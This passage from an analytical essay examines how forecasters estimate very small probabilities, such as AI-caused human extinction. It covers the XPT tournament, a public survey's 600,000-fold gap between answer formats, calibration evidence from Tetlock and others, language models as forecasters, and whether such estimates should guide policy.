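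Physicists have offered even smaller numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, spoke at Oxford of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the reasoning behind that figure had just a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, the overall chance of disaster could be below 10⁻⁴⁰ only if the chance of disaster given a flaw were below 10⁻³¹.

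Extra uncertainty could just as well lower a forecast of 40% as raise it, but it raises a forecast of one in a billion, because almost any other number someone might arrive at is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply this argument to their own method. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take a report's one in a billion at face value. If their method would give one in a million, the remaining 10% chance that they are right still raises the answer to about one in ten million.

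### Why there is no universal floor

A forecaster is sometimes right to give a probability below, say, 1 in 9,900. In a lottery with ten million tickets and one winner, the tickets' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If every ticket were given at least a 1 in 9,900 chance, the total would be at least about 100,000%, which would mean roughly a thousand winners.

The formula still gives a tiny probability in this case, because doubt about the argument doesn't favour any particular ticket. Even if the organiser has rigged the draw, a player with no connection to the organiser still has about a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, so P(X|not A) is as small as P(X|A). Ord and colleagues accept the point, and remark that nobody could run lotteries if we couldn't estimate probabilities below one in a million.

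The same is true of very specific predictions about AI. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the chance that a milestone arrives in a given minute of next year is, on average, at most 1 in 525,600. Even if a forecaster's theory of AI progress is badly wrong, there may be no reason to expect the milestone in one of those minutes more than in another.

P(X|not A) can also be tiny for events that aren't one of many equally likely outcomes. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be here to observe the alternative. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original estimate.

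Anyone who gives a tiny probability therefore also needs to say how likely the event would be if their main argument failed. "I don't know" is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't support a probability of one in a million.

### Two milestones due within a year

Suppose the best AI system scores 42% on a new test, and the milestone is a score of 90% within a year. Scores have risen by an average of 10 points a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 8 points. The required gain of 48 points is 4.75 standard deviations above the average. If yearly gains follow a normal distribution, the chance of a gain at least that large is about one in a million.

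Here A is the assumption that next year's gain follows that curve. A forecaster who is 99% sure of A, and gives success a 1% chance if A is false, gets the 1 in 9,900 from before. But 99% is far too high, because the forecaster estimated the spread from a few years of data, and a new training method or a much larger budget could suddenly change the pace. If the curve has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the chance of reaching 90% in that case is 5%, the forecast becomes 1%. That is ten thousand times the probability from the curve alone and no longer near zero. The 5% is also a guess, but the forecaster could improve it by counting how often scores on other tests have risen that much in a year.

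The same forecaster may be just as unsure about the pace of AI progress when estimating the chance that an AI-run factory will be operating on the Moon within a year. That uncertainty matters much less here, because even a vastly more capable AI would need rockets, machinery and time to build the factory. If the chance is at most one in a million whether or not AI progress speeds up, the overall forecast is also at most one in a million. That figure must include the chance that the forecaster is wrong about the rockets.

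With a one-year deadline, the possibility of being wrong about what machines can ever do also adds little to a forecast. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that no machine will ever reach some milestone, and thinks that if this is wrong, the milestone is equally likely to arrive in any of the next 50 years. The researcher's probability for the coming year is then 10% of 2%, or 0.2%, which rounds to 0% if the survey accepts only whole numbers.

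## Why can the same people answer 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another?

FRI also put the XPT's extinction questions to the public, surveying 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. FRI then went back to the same sample, showed people a list of events with known probabilities, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X", which produced a median of 1 in 30 million.

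The list had ten reference events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Outcome by 2100 | Median, percentages | Median, "1 in X" with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

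The public's percentage answers fall between the XPT medians for superforecasters and experts. The public gave 2% for AI, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, and 5% for any cause, compared with 1% and 6%. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said this match at first raised the question of whether FRI had learned anything from its specialists that it couldn't have learned from random people online.

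Changing the question format moved the public's median much further than the gap between experts and superforecasters on AI extinction in the XPT. Over four months of argument, the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38% and the experts' from 6% to 3%, leaving the groups a factor of eight apart. That gap is 0.9 in base-10 log-odds, compared with 5.8 between the public's two medians. In a world of 8 billion people, 2% amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and 1 in 30 million to about 270.

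Rounding can't explain the gap. Someone who thought the chance was 1 in 30 million and felt obliged to give a whole percentage would have typed 0, yet at least half of the respondents gave 2% or more.

AI's share of the total extinction risk hardly changed. Dividing one median by the other is crude, but it gives a share of 40% in the percentage answers and 50% in the "1 in X" answers. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, found something similar when they asked laypeople in four formally equivalent ways how lethal various causes of death were. People ranked the causes in much the same order each time, and fairly close to the order in public health statistics, but their absolute estimates varied enormously across formats.

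### A shorter list

Everyone in the second survey got a new format and a list of very rare events as examples. They had also answered the question once already, and seeing it again with these examples may have led them to think the researchers found their first answers too high. The factor of 600,000 therefore measures the combined effect of all these changes. It is also the ratio of two medians, so any one person's answer may have changed by a different factor.

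People may simply have taken their cue from the rare examples when choosing a number. To check this, FRI surveyed the public again with the lowest-probability events removed from the list. According to Karger, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger thought these people might be badly miscalibrated, or might only be trying to say that they think the risk is very low.

Either way, their answers depend on where the researchers end the list. Suppose one list ends with a newborn becoming president and another with lightning. Someone who always picks the last entry would put AI extinction at 1 in 10 million on the first list and 1 in 300,000 on the second, a 33-fold difference caused only by the choice of list. If more than half of a sample did this, the median would be whatever probability the researchers had put last.

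Karger gave no count beyond "several", so it isn't clear how much this habit affected the original result. Copying the newborn figure can't fully explain that result, because at least half of the respondents gave 1 in 30 million or less, which is at most a third of the newborn figure.

### Changing only the scale

Experiments on other topics have changed the response scale without adding any examples. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) gave 191 young adults, most of them students, short descriptions of 32 invented psychiatric patients. Participants judged the probability that each patient would harm someone else within three years. Half used a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The other half used a scale that began with "less than 1 chance in 1,000", 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, and ended with "greater than 40%". Slovic and Monahan then repeated the experiment,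 using eight of the patients, with 137 forensic clinicians who averaged 12 years in practice.

| | Young adults | Forensic clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability, scale in tens | 44% | 41% |
| Mean probability, scale with small options | 12% | 19% |
| Share of answers at 10% or below, scale in tens | 11% | 20% |
| Share of answers at 10% or below, scale with small options | about two thirds | 49% |
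| Correlation between the two scales' average ratings of each patient | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The two scales put the patients in almost the same order but produced very different probabilities. Participants also said whether each patient was dangerous. Among the young adults whose answers showed a clear cut-off, the typical person began calling patients dangerous at 60% on the scale in tens and at 20% on the other. Both points are about three fifths of the way along their scales. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had used the options like ratings from 1 to 11 or 1 to 13, so only the order of the options was meaningful.

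This is close to what psychologists call anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. A response scale shows them several such numbers. In *Accidents, Disease, and the Greenhouse Effect*, Eiser and Hoepfner (1991) asked 146 members of the public to estimate deaths from each of 20 causes. People whose answer categories covered a low range gave lower estimates than people whose categories covered a high range.

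Typing a number also affects the answer. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) found that people gave fewer answers of 0%, 50% and 100% when they marked a point on a line than when they typed a number, especially if they were less at ease with numbers. Some people type 50% to mean that they have no idea, which could raise a median slightly. If a tenth of a sample did this, removing them would only move the median to what had been the 45th percentile.

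People's stated beliefs also tend to shift towards the middle of the available range, an effect examined in *Central tendency bias in belief elicitation* (Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues, 2020). The middle of a percentage scale is 50%, so this bias would raise any small probability and could help to explain the 2%. It can't explain the 1 in 30 million, because the midpoint in ratio terms of a list from 1 in 2 to 1 in 10 million is about 1 in 4,500, and the public's median was thousands of times lower.

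Changing the response scale shifted the estimates of the people judging the patients by a factor of two to four, far less than the 600,000-fold gap between 2% and 1 in 30 million. But their lowest option was "less than 1 chance in 1,000", so they couldn't go much lower. The "1 in X" format has no lowest option, and adding three zeros to X is easy, while writing 1 in 30 million as a percentage means typing 0.0000033.

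### Saying "very low" in two formats

People with no definite number in mind may choose one that sounds suitably small. They mostly see percentages in settings such as elections, where the numbers run from about 5% to 95%, and they see "1 in a million" in connection with lotteries. One critic of the survey pointed out that 0.1% sounds low and 1 in 1,000 sounds high, although they are equal. A respondent who thinks AI extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might then write 1% or 2% in one format and 1 in several million in the other without changing their mind.

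Some evidence from clinicians fits this account. For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent case summaries of real psychiatric patients to members of a professional association, and 409 replied. Some estimated the probability that a patient would harm someone, while others estimated how many similar patients would. Clinicians gave lower numbers on the frequency scales, but they considered a patient a higher risk than clinicians who gave the same number on a probability scale. They seem to have used smaller numbers to express the same concern, perhaps because a frequency makes people picture the patients who turn violent.

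The wording "1 in X" may strengthen the effect. People tend to see a 1 in 50 chance as larger than a 20 in 1,000 chance, even though the two are equal. Savadori (2025) ran ten preregistered experiments to find out why, and greater empathy with the one person affected did not explain it. However, this research compares two kinds of ratio, not a ratio with a percentage. Explanations that rely on picturing victims are also hard to apply to extinction, because there is no group of 30 million worlds of which one dies.

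If respondents are expressing a level of concern, their views about what to do should stay the same when the number changes. The clinicians in the 1994 study called about 33% of cases dangerous and wanted to compel treatment in about 35% with either scale, even though their probabilities were half as high on one of them. The young adults were less consistent. On the scale with small options, they called 30.5% of cases dangerous instead of 37.0%, and favoured coercion in 40.4% instead of 48.6%.

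FRI could run the same check on extinction by asking people, after they answer in either format, how much governments should spend on preventing it. If those who say 2% and those who say 1 in 30 million want to spend the same amount, neither number would be much use in a cost-benefit calculation.

### Did the examples correct a mistake?

A more favourable view of the second survey is that it gave people information they lacked. Karger believes that most people don't know how to think about chances of one in a million, or even 1%, because they seldom deal with such small chances in daily life. Someone who says 2% may not know how far that is from 1 in 300,000. If so, examples should bring answers closer to the truth.

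Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people overestimate how often rare causes of death occur and underestimate common ones, so an answer of 2% for a very rare event, given without examples for comparison, would not be surprising. Examples can also raise estimates. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised it to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of around 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, and Karger said that nobody yet knew whether examples help on average.

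For extinction from any cause, though, the examples seem to have pushed people's estimates too low. XPT experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000. The risk from all causes can't be lower than the risk from natural causes, but the public's second median for all causes, 1 in 15 million, is 600 times lower than that estimate. A rougher calculation also suggests the public's figure is too low. If an asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs strikes once in 66 million years, the chance of one by 2100 is about 1 in 850,000. Even if such an impact had only a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, the risk of extinction from it would be about 1 in 8.5 million, which is higher than the public's figure for all causes.

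This doesn't justify the original 5%, which may be far too high. It also isn't direct evidence about AI, for which no geological record exists. Karger grants that it is hard to reason from lightning to AI extinction, because only lightning has a base rate.

In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) cite 1979 work by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and describe two opposite errors. People usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but when someone makes them think about the event, they treat it as much larger than it is. On this account, asking about extinction at all inflates the answer, and a list of remote events might return people to their usual neglect. The parallel is loose because Kahneman and Tversky studied how much weight people give to known probabilities when choosing between gambles, and a person can overweight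 a 1% chance while stating it correctly as 1%.

FRI and Morris note that some supporters of the precautionary principle argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, society should treat a catastrophe with the smaller forecast as though it had the larger one. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the post, replied that the direction of the errors matters. Pinsent expected people to say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because they so rarely think about events that unlikely. In that case, the precautionary rule would add caution to forecasts that are already too high. The public's answer for extinction from any cause suggests that a list of rare events can instead lead people to give numbers that are too low.

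### Comparisons that would separate the causes

A proper test would give each combination of format and examples to a different group of people, so that nobody answers twice. FRI's public survey tested only two of these combinations: percentages without examples, and "1 in X" with examples of rare events. The table shows the expected answers for three others, depending on which cause was mainly responsible for the drop.

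| Main cause of the drop | "1 in X", no examples | Percentages, same rare examples | "1 in X", common examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages keep answers high | Far below 2% | About 2% | Far below 2% |
| Rare examples pull answers down | About 2% | Far below 2% | About 2% or higher |
| People want to say "very low" | A familiar long shot, such as 1 in a million | Near the rarest example | Near the rarest example |

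Soon after FRI published its results, readers proposed versions of the last two tests. One would list the same rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003% and the newborn president at 0.00001%. The other would keep the "1 in X" format but include nothing rarer than dying in a car accident, at about 1 in 100. A median near 1 in 100 on that second list would suggest that people were using the bottom of the list to mean "very low".

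Researchers can't tell from any of these combinations whether examples of rare events mislead people or inform them, because the estimates fall in both cases. To find out, they need questions with known answers, such as death rates.

The closest existing experiments are the three studies in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (Persoskie and Downs, 2015). People estimated the likelihood of various hazards in formats such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", with or without a set of comparison risks. The format strongly affected the size of the estimates, and showing comparison risks did not weaken this effect. The comparisons also reduced gross overestimates of rare events but changed estimates for more common ones relatively little.

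The format and the examples probably both contributed to the public's 600,000-fold drop. How much each contributed is unknown, and it may differ for extinction, which people have never experienced. The examples spread the estimates over a wider range, but Persoskie and Downs found no sign that comparisons made people's numbers agree better with their answers on other kinds of scale, so there is no evidence that the examples made the estimates reflect what people thought more accurately.

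### Would experts and superforecasters move as far?

An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that the effect had probably influenced XPT participants less. Most of the experts already had considered views, so the wording was less likely to change their answers, and superforecasters are more fluent in probabilities than educated members of the public.

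The superforecasters' other answers give this some support. They answered in percentages, with no list of examples, and their median for human extinction caused by AI by 2030 was still 0.0001%. The format therefore did not confine them to numbers between 1 and 99.

In ESPAI, respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities. This is weak evidence that experts' high percentages aren't just careless mistakes, since more thought should then have led to lower ones. But worrying about AI also leads people to think about it, so the thinking may not have raised their estimates. ESPAI also asked everyone for percentages, so its results can't show what the same researchers would have answered in a "1 in X" format.

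Critics of the XPT figures accept that experts are probably less affected by question format, but argue that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. One critic gave the example of a thousandfold drop for superforecasters and a ten-thousandfold drop for experts. Those factors would reduce the XPT medians from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000 for superforecasters and from 3% to about 1 in 330,000 for experts. Both estimates would then be far below the level at which AI extinction usually enters policy debates, and the experts' estimate would be slightly lower than the superforecasters'.

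A much smaller shift than that would change how we interpret the XPT. If the new format lowered the experts' median by a factor of ten and left the superforecasters' unchanged, the experts would be at 0.3% and the superforecasters at 0.38%, and the best-known disagreement in the tournament would disappear.

Professional experience only partly protected the forensic clinicians from the scale effect. Changing the scale lowered their average probability by a factor of 2.2, compared with 3.7 for the young adults, though Slovic and Monahan described the two effects as almost equally large. The effect reappeared in 2000 when Slovic and colleagues used real cases instead of invented patients, which might have put the clinicians at a disadvantage. Neither asking for frequencies nor teaching people how to make such judgments removed it. AI researchers are arguably worse placed to resist the effect,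 because clinicians at least learn in some cases whether a patient became violent.

XPT participants who gave high probabilities for one kind of catastrophe tended to give high ones for the others, including nuclear war and pandemics. Karger thinks this may come from a general belief about how fragile the world is, or from some risks increasing others, as when AI makes biological weapons easier to build. But it may also reflect how people use numbers, since the same pattern would appear if some people write 1% for anything remote and others write 0.001%. Asking each participant about a few rare events of known frequency would show which of them do this.

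Karger said in September 2024 that FRI had not yet tried the reference events on superforecasters or domain experts, but might later. No such test appears to have been published since. He advises people who use the XPT's numbers in models to widen their ranges, because nobody knows how much the numbers reflect beliefs about extinction rather than the way FRI asked the question.

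## How well calibrated are forecasters at the extremes?

Comparing such answers with actual outcomes would help show whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the truth. For very small probabilities, this takes more questions than almost any forecaster has answered.

Suppose a forecaster gives a near-zero probability to n independent events and none of them happens. If each really had probability p, the chance of such a clean record is (1−p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would make the record less than 5% likely, which leaves an upper limit of

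$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A clean record on 100 questions therefore shows only that the events happen less than about 3% of the time.

| Claim to support | Questions needed if no event happens | Questions needed if one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 30 | 47 |
| Under 1% | 300 | 470 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Under one in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

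Even these numbers are optimistic. If the events happen 0.5% of the time, a claim of "under 1%" is true, but there is only a 22% chance that none of the events will happen across 300 questions.

### Questions that share a cause

The n in the 3/n rule is the number of independent questions. Suppose there are 300 questions, each about whether AI will pass a different test by next December, but the tests fall into 30 groups of ten similar tests, and any system that passes one test in a group will pass the other nine. The 300 questions then count as 30, and if AI passes none of the tests, that shows only that the rate is below 10%. Repeated forecasts on one question add even less. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Good Judgment Project collected over a million forecasts about only a little over 500 events.

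A rare shared cause is a worse problem for measuring calibration, because even a long record may not contain it. Imagine 3,000 AI milestones that each have a 0.1% chance of arriving in an ordinary year and a 50% chance in a year with a major breakthrough, which happens once a century. Each milestone's chance of arriving in the coming year is then about 0.6%. But in 99 years out of 100, about three of the 3,000 will arrive, and forecasts of 0.1% will look well calibrated.

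When many questions depend on the same event, forecasters can also gain by gambling on that event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025, much of which depends on who wins the 2024 election. A forecaster who treats one candidate as certain to win has an even chance of an excellent score, and so is much more likely to top the ranking than one who honestly averages over both results.

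Errors in recording outcomes can also make accurate forecasts near zero look too low. Paleka and colleagues report error rates of 1% to 5% when software looked up the answers to automatically written questions. Suppose 1% of answers are wrong, in either direction, and someone correctly gives 0.1% to each of 3,000 events. About three events will happen, but about 33 will be recorded as having happened. The forecaster will seem to have understated the risk elevenfold, and would have earned a better log score by saying 1.1%.

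### People who felt certain

The classic experiments used factual questions with known answers, so there was no need to wait for outcomes. In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people questions with two possible answers, such as which of two causes of death was more common, and had them state the odds that they had chosen correctly. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 were wrong 27% of the time instead of 1%. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were still wrong 10% to 15% of the time, at least a thousand times as often as their odds implied.

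Misunderstanding the scale doesn't explain this overconfidence. In one repetition, the researchers first gave a 20-minute lecture on odds and probability, and people still said 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 would have been right. In another, 13 of 19 people agreed to bet real money on their most confident answers, 12% of which were wrong. But according to the textbook, general-knowledge questions seem to produce unusually high overconfidence, so a thousandfold error on them doesn't imply a thousandfold error in forecasts.

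The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock writes in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the project ran from 1984 to 2003 and drew on 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position, and that experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10. Tetlock puts the total at 28,000 predictions, while a review of the sequel, *Superforecasting*, puts it at 82,361, probably because one total counts questions and the other counts outcomes.

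*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that about 15% of the outcomes experts had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they had called certain did not. Specialist knowledge and long experience made no difference. Rounding accounts for some of this, because an expert who thought an outcome was 4% likely had to choose 0 or 1 (10%) on the scale. But even if every zero had been rounded down from just under 5%, only about 5% of those outcomes would have happened if the experts were well calibrated. Unless many of the "nearly impossible" outcomes had been rated above zero, they happened at least three times as often as the experts thought they would.

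### Better forecasters, easier questions

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project were much better calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) studied three years of their forecasts and found that confidence roughly matched accuracy. Forecasters were overconfident by about three percentage points, mainly in their most confident forecasts, and training and teamwork together reduced this to one point. This is consistent with Friedman and colleagues' rounding tests, in which raising ordinary forecasters' lowest answers to about 7% improved their log scores.

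An error of one percentage point is excellent for a 30% forecast, but for a 0.5% forecast it could mean that the true rate is three times as high. The project also wasn't designed to test small probabilities. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that its sponsor, a research agency of the US intelligence community, looked for questions to which experts assigned probabilities between 10% and 90%. Many of the forecasts near zero were presumably made late in a question's life, when little time remained for the event to happen. Such forecasts are easier to get right than forecasts of whether an untried technology will work within ten years.

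The project also could not have confirmed a forecast of 0.1%. If its forecasters had given 0.1% to all 500 or so events and none had happened, the upper limit on the true rate would still have been 0.6%. For the 899 Metaculus questions in the comparison of averaging methods, the limit would have been 0.33% if none of the events had happened, but 36% of them did. Although real-money markets have many more contracts, the longshot bias tends to keep their prices for unlikely events too high.

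Calibration charts can also hide errors in very small probabilities, because they group forecasts into bins. A bin for everything below 10% might hold 100 forecasts of 9% and 100 of 0.1%. If all the forecasts are right, about nine of the 200 events will happen. If the events given 0.1% really have a 1% chance, about ten will, and one extra event is too few to reveal the tenfold error.

Perfect calibration doesn't prove skill. Paleka and colleagues describe a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them will win. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and 0.5% to each of the rest, and one of the favourites wins. This second forecaster looks worse calibrated, since one in five events given 10% happened, but the forecasts are more informative. Their total log penalty over the 100 questions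 is 3.2, compared with 5.6 for the forecaster who gave everyone 1%.

Bridge experts, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and according to the textbook, they all get regular feedback. A forecaster who gives a different event a 1% chance every day would see three or four happen in a typical year and could learn from that, but someone who gives 0.1% to each of a dozen AI milestones will most likely never see one happen.

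### Too high for bombs, too low for borders

Whether small probabilities are too high or too low over long periods seems to depend on the subject. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen experts took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They forecast which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which would see their borders change or a region break away.

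| Period | New nuclear powers: share that happened | Average forecast error (points) | Border changes: share that happened | Average forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 2 too high | 10% | 3 too low |
| 10 years | 10% | 0 | 13% | 1 too low |
| 25 years | 12% | 6 too high | 23% | 3 too low |

People overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, and neither error grew steadily with time. But the samples were small. With 42 nuclear questions, one more event would have raised the observed rate by more than two percentage points. The 25-year figures include five nuclear events, but only three were distinct, because Pakistan and North Korea were each counted once for 1988 and once for 1997. Those three were not independent either, since Pakistan tested its bombs in 1998 just after India did.

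The scale was also too coarse near zero. It ran in steps of 10 points, and the researchers told people to answer 0 if they felt closer to 0 than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were 0. The researchers now regret that choice, because an answer of 0 could mean any probability below 5%.

A zero for a short period also causes trouble when someone extends it to a longer one. If a risk stays constant and each period is independent, the chance over T periods is

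$$P = 1-(1-f)^T$$

where f is the chance in one period. A 4% chance in five years becomes 18% over 25 years, but a 4% that someone has rounded to 0 remains 0 however long the period. Participants did raise their forecasts for longer periods, but Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who started at 10% or more raised them by less than the formula requires. Someone who makes that mistake can have a sound forecast for next year and one for 2100 that is far too low.

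The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war. Specialists in nuclear proliferation put the chance within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so over the 10- and 25-year questions the specialists had the better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, reversing the ranking. The absence of a war doesn't settle who was right, because even if the true risk had been 5% every year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without one.

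### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, which should make long records easier to collect, but early models avoided probabilities near zero. A developer of one early forecasting system said in 2024 that its models tended not to give probabilities below 5%, even when the evidence supported them. Because the Brier score barely penalises errors near zero, a developer who trains or selects models by that score has little reason to fix this. The system's probabilities that an event would and would not happen also generally didn't add up to 100%, according to the same developer. A model that gives a milestone a 4% chance of arriving and a 90% chance of not arriving has in effect given two forecasts of the milestone, 4% and 10%.

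Later models seem less prone to avoid extreme probabilities. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions, with an average of 38 days between forecast and outcome. The models were typically overconfident about events they rated as likely, but Lu judged them "decently well-calibrated" for events they gave less than a 10% chance. Because that judgment covers the whole range below 10%, it can't show whether a forecast of 0.5% was any better than one of 5%.

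Lu also concludes that expert forecasters were far ahead of the models, but this compares the experts' median Brier score, 0.0225, with the mean score of the best model, OpenAI's o3, which was 0.135. The experts' mean was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's, though they answered only 157 of the 334 questions in the main set. On a smaller set, their mean was 0.122 and the best model's was about 0.13. The gap between the experts' median and mean shows that they were usually close but occasionally missed badly, and at the extremes those bad misses matter most.

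ForecastBench, a continuously updated test from FRI, avoids a common flaw by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Each set has 1,000 questions drawn from nine sources, including markets and databases of conflicts and prices (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). In the first round, superforecasters clearly beat the best model on the 200 questions that people also answered. The models in that round are long out of date, as are Lu's. The best human forecasters on Metaculus still led the bots in May 2026, but a lead in overall accuracy doesn't show who is better at probabilities below 1%.

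Half of ForecastBench's questions for models pair two events and ask for the probability of each combination, including both happening. Like combination contracts on markets, these pairs yield many small probabilities from ordinary events, so they could provide more evidence about forecasts near zero. However, no people answered them, and the benchmark uses the Brier score. It also grades forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the latest crowd forecast. If a contract trades at 3 cents when the true probability is 0.1%, a model that answers 0.1% will get a worse provisional grade than one that copies the price.

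A model that has read human forecasts may repeat them, including any errors in probabilities near zero. Paleka and colleagues note, for example, that people had been betting and explaining their reasons on Manifold since May 2023 about whether AI would reach at least bronze at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

Tests on past events can make a model look better or worse at forecasting than it is. Suppose a model in 2025 has to answer a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an answer known by 2025 must be no. The model can answer 0% without any skill at forecasting. But when researchers write questions from old news stories, they get too many events that happened, because newspapers seldom report events that didn't happen. A well-calibrated model will then seem to have given unlikely events too little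 probability.

### Should these numbers guide policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a probability can rest on the record of similar past events, as with insurers' accident records, on a well-tested theory, as with astronomers' calculations of asteroid paths, or on someone's judgment. Extinction by AI has no similar past events and no accepted theory, which leaves judgment, and nobody has shown that anyone's judgment is accurate for events this rare. They also argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and they don't think a forecaster's hunch becomes such a reason when it is written as a number.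 They favor policies that help across a wide range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible, and reject costly ones such as restricting AI development.

The 3/n rule supports their point about accuracy. To back a claim that a type of catastrophe has less than a 1% chance per century, we would need about 300 independent centuries without one. A forecaster's good record on elections can't substitute for that evidence. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, who have spent years defending forecasting tournaments, concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody has tested how quickly this happens.

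The usual reply is that governments already act on probabilities, whether or not they state them. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers made this argument against the risk analyst Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who prefer strong precautions against the worst disasters to forecasting them. No government can guard against every imaginable disaster, such as one caused by genetically modified crops or a particle collider, so it has to judge which are too improbable to act on.

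The same reply applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, although they recommend less precaution where Taleb recommends more. Suppose a restriction on AI would do as much harm as 80,000 deaths but is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. Rejecting it on a comparison of expected deaths makes sense only if it would lower the probability of the catastrophe by less than 0.01 percentage points. A minister who rejects it without giving a number has still taken a position on whether the reduction is that small. Publishing the number would at least let critics challenge it.

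Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably answer that a bad estimate can do more harm when it is published than when a minister holds it privately, because a published number looks like a measurement. They also prefer policies that work under many estimates, which reduces the number of decisions that depend on a single one. Some decisions still do, because some precautions are worth taking at a probability of 1% but not at 0.01%, and the available forecasts span that range.

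Better forecasters would help less with rare events than their scores suggest. In the rough figures that Tetlock, Lu and Mellers use for superforecasters, an alarm that catches half of the events that happen also goes off for 16% of those that don't. If 10% of the events happen, about one alarm in four is correct, but if the same skill carried over to events that happen 0.1% of the time, about one in 320 would be correct.

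Tetlock, Lu and Mellers want tournaments to concentrate on early warning signs because these happen often enough to score. They ask what a prudent US president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefers had raised their estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a scored track record. For AI, forecasters could build such a record by predicting whether models will pass particular safety or capability tests. They would still have to judge how much a failed test raises the chance of a catastrophe, and no tournament can score that judgment.

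## How often have AI milestones with small forecast probabilities come about?

The XPT provides a first, small record of this kind for AI. By mid-2025, FRI could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what had happened. Four were about how well AI would do on a well-known test, and on all four it did better than the typical participant expected. The last two columns show the probability each group gave to AI's actual result.

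| Test | What participants had to forecast | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Best AI score in 2024 on contest problems, without multiple choice | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | Best AI score in 2024 on multiple-choice exams, from secondary-school to postgraduate level | 7.2% | 25% |
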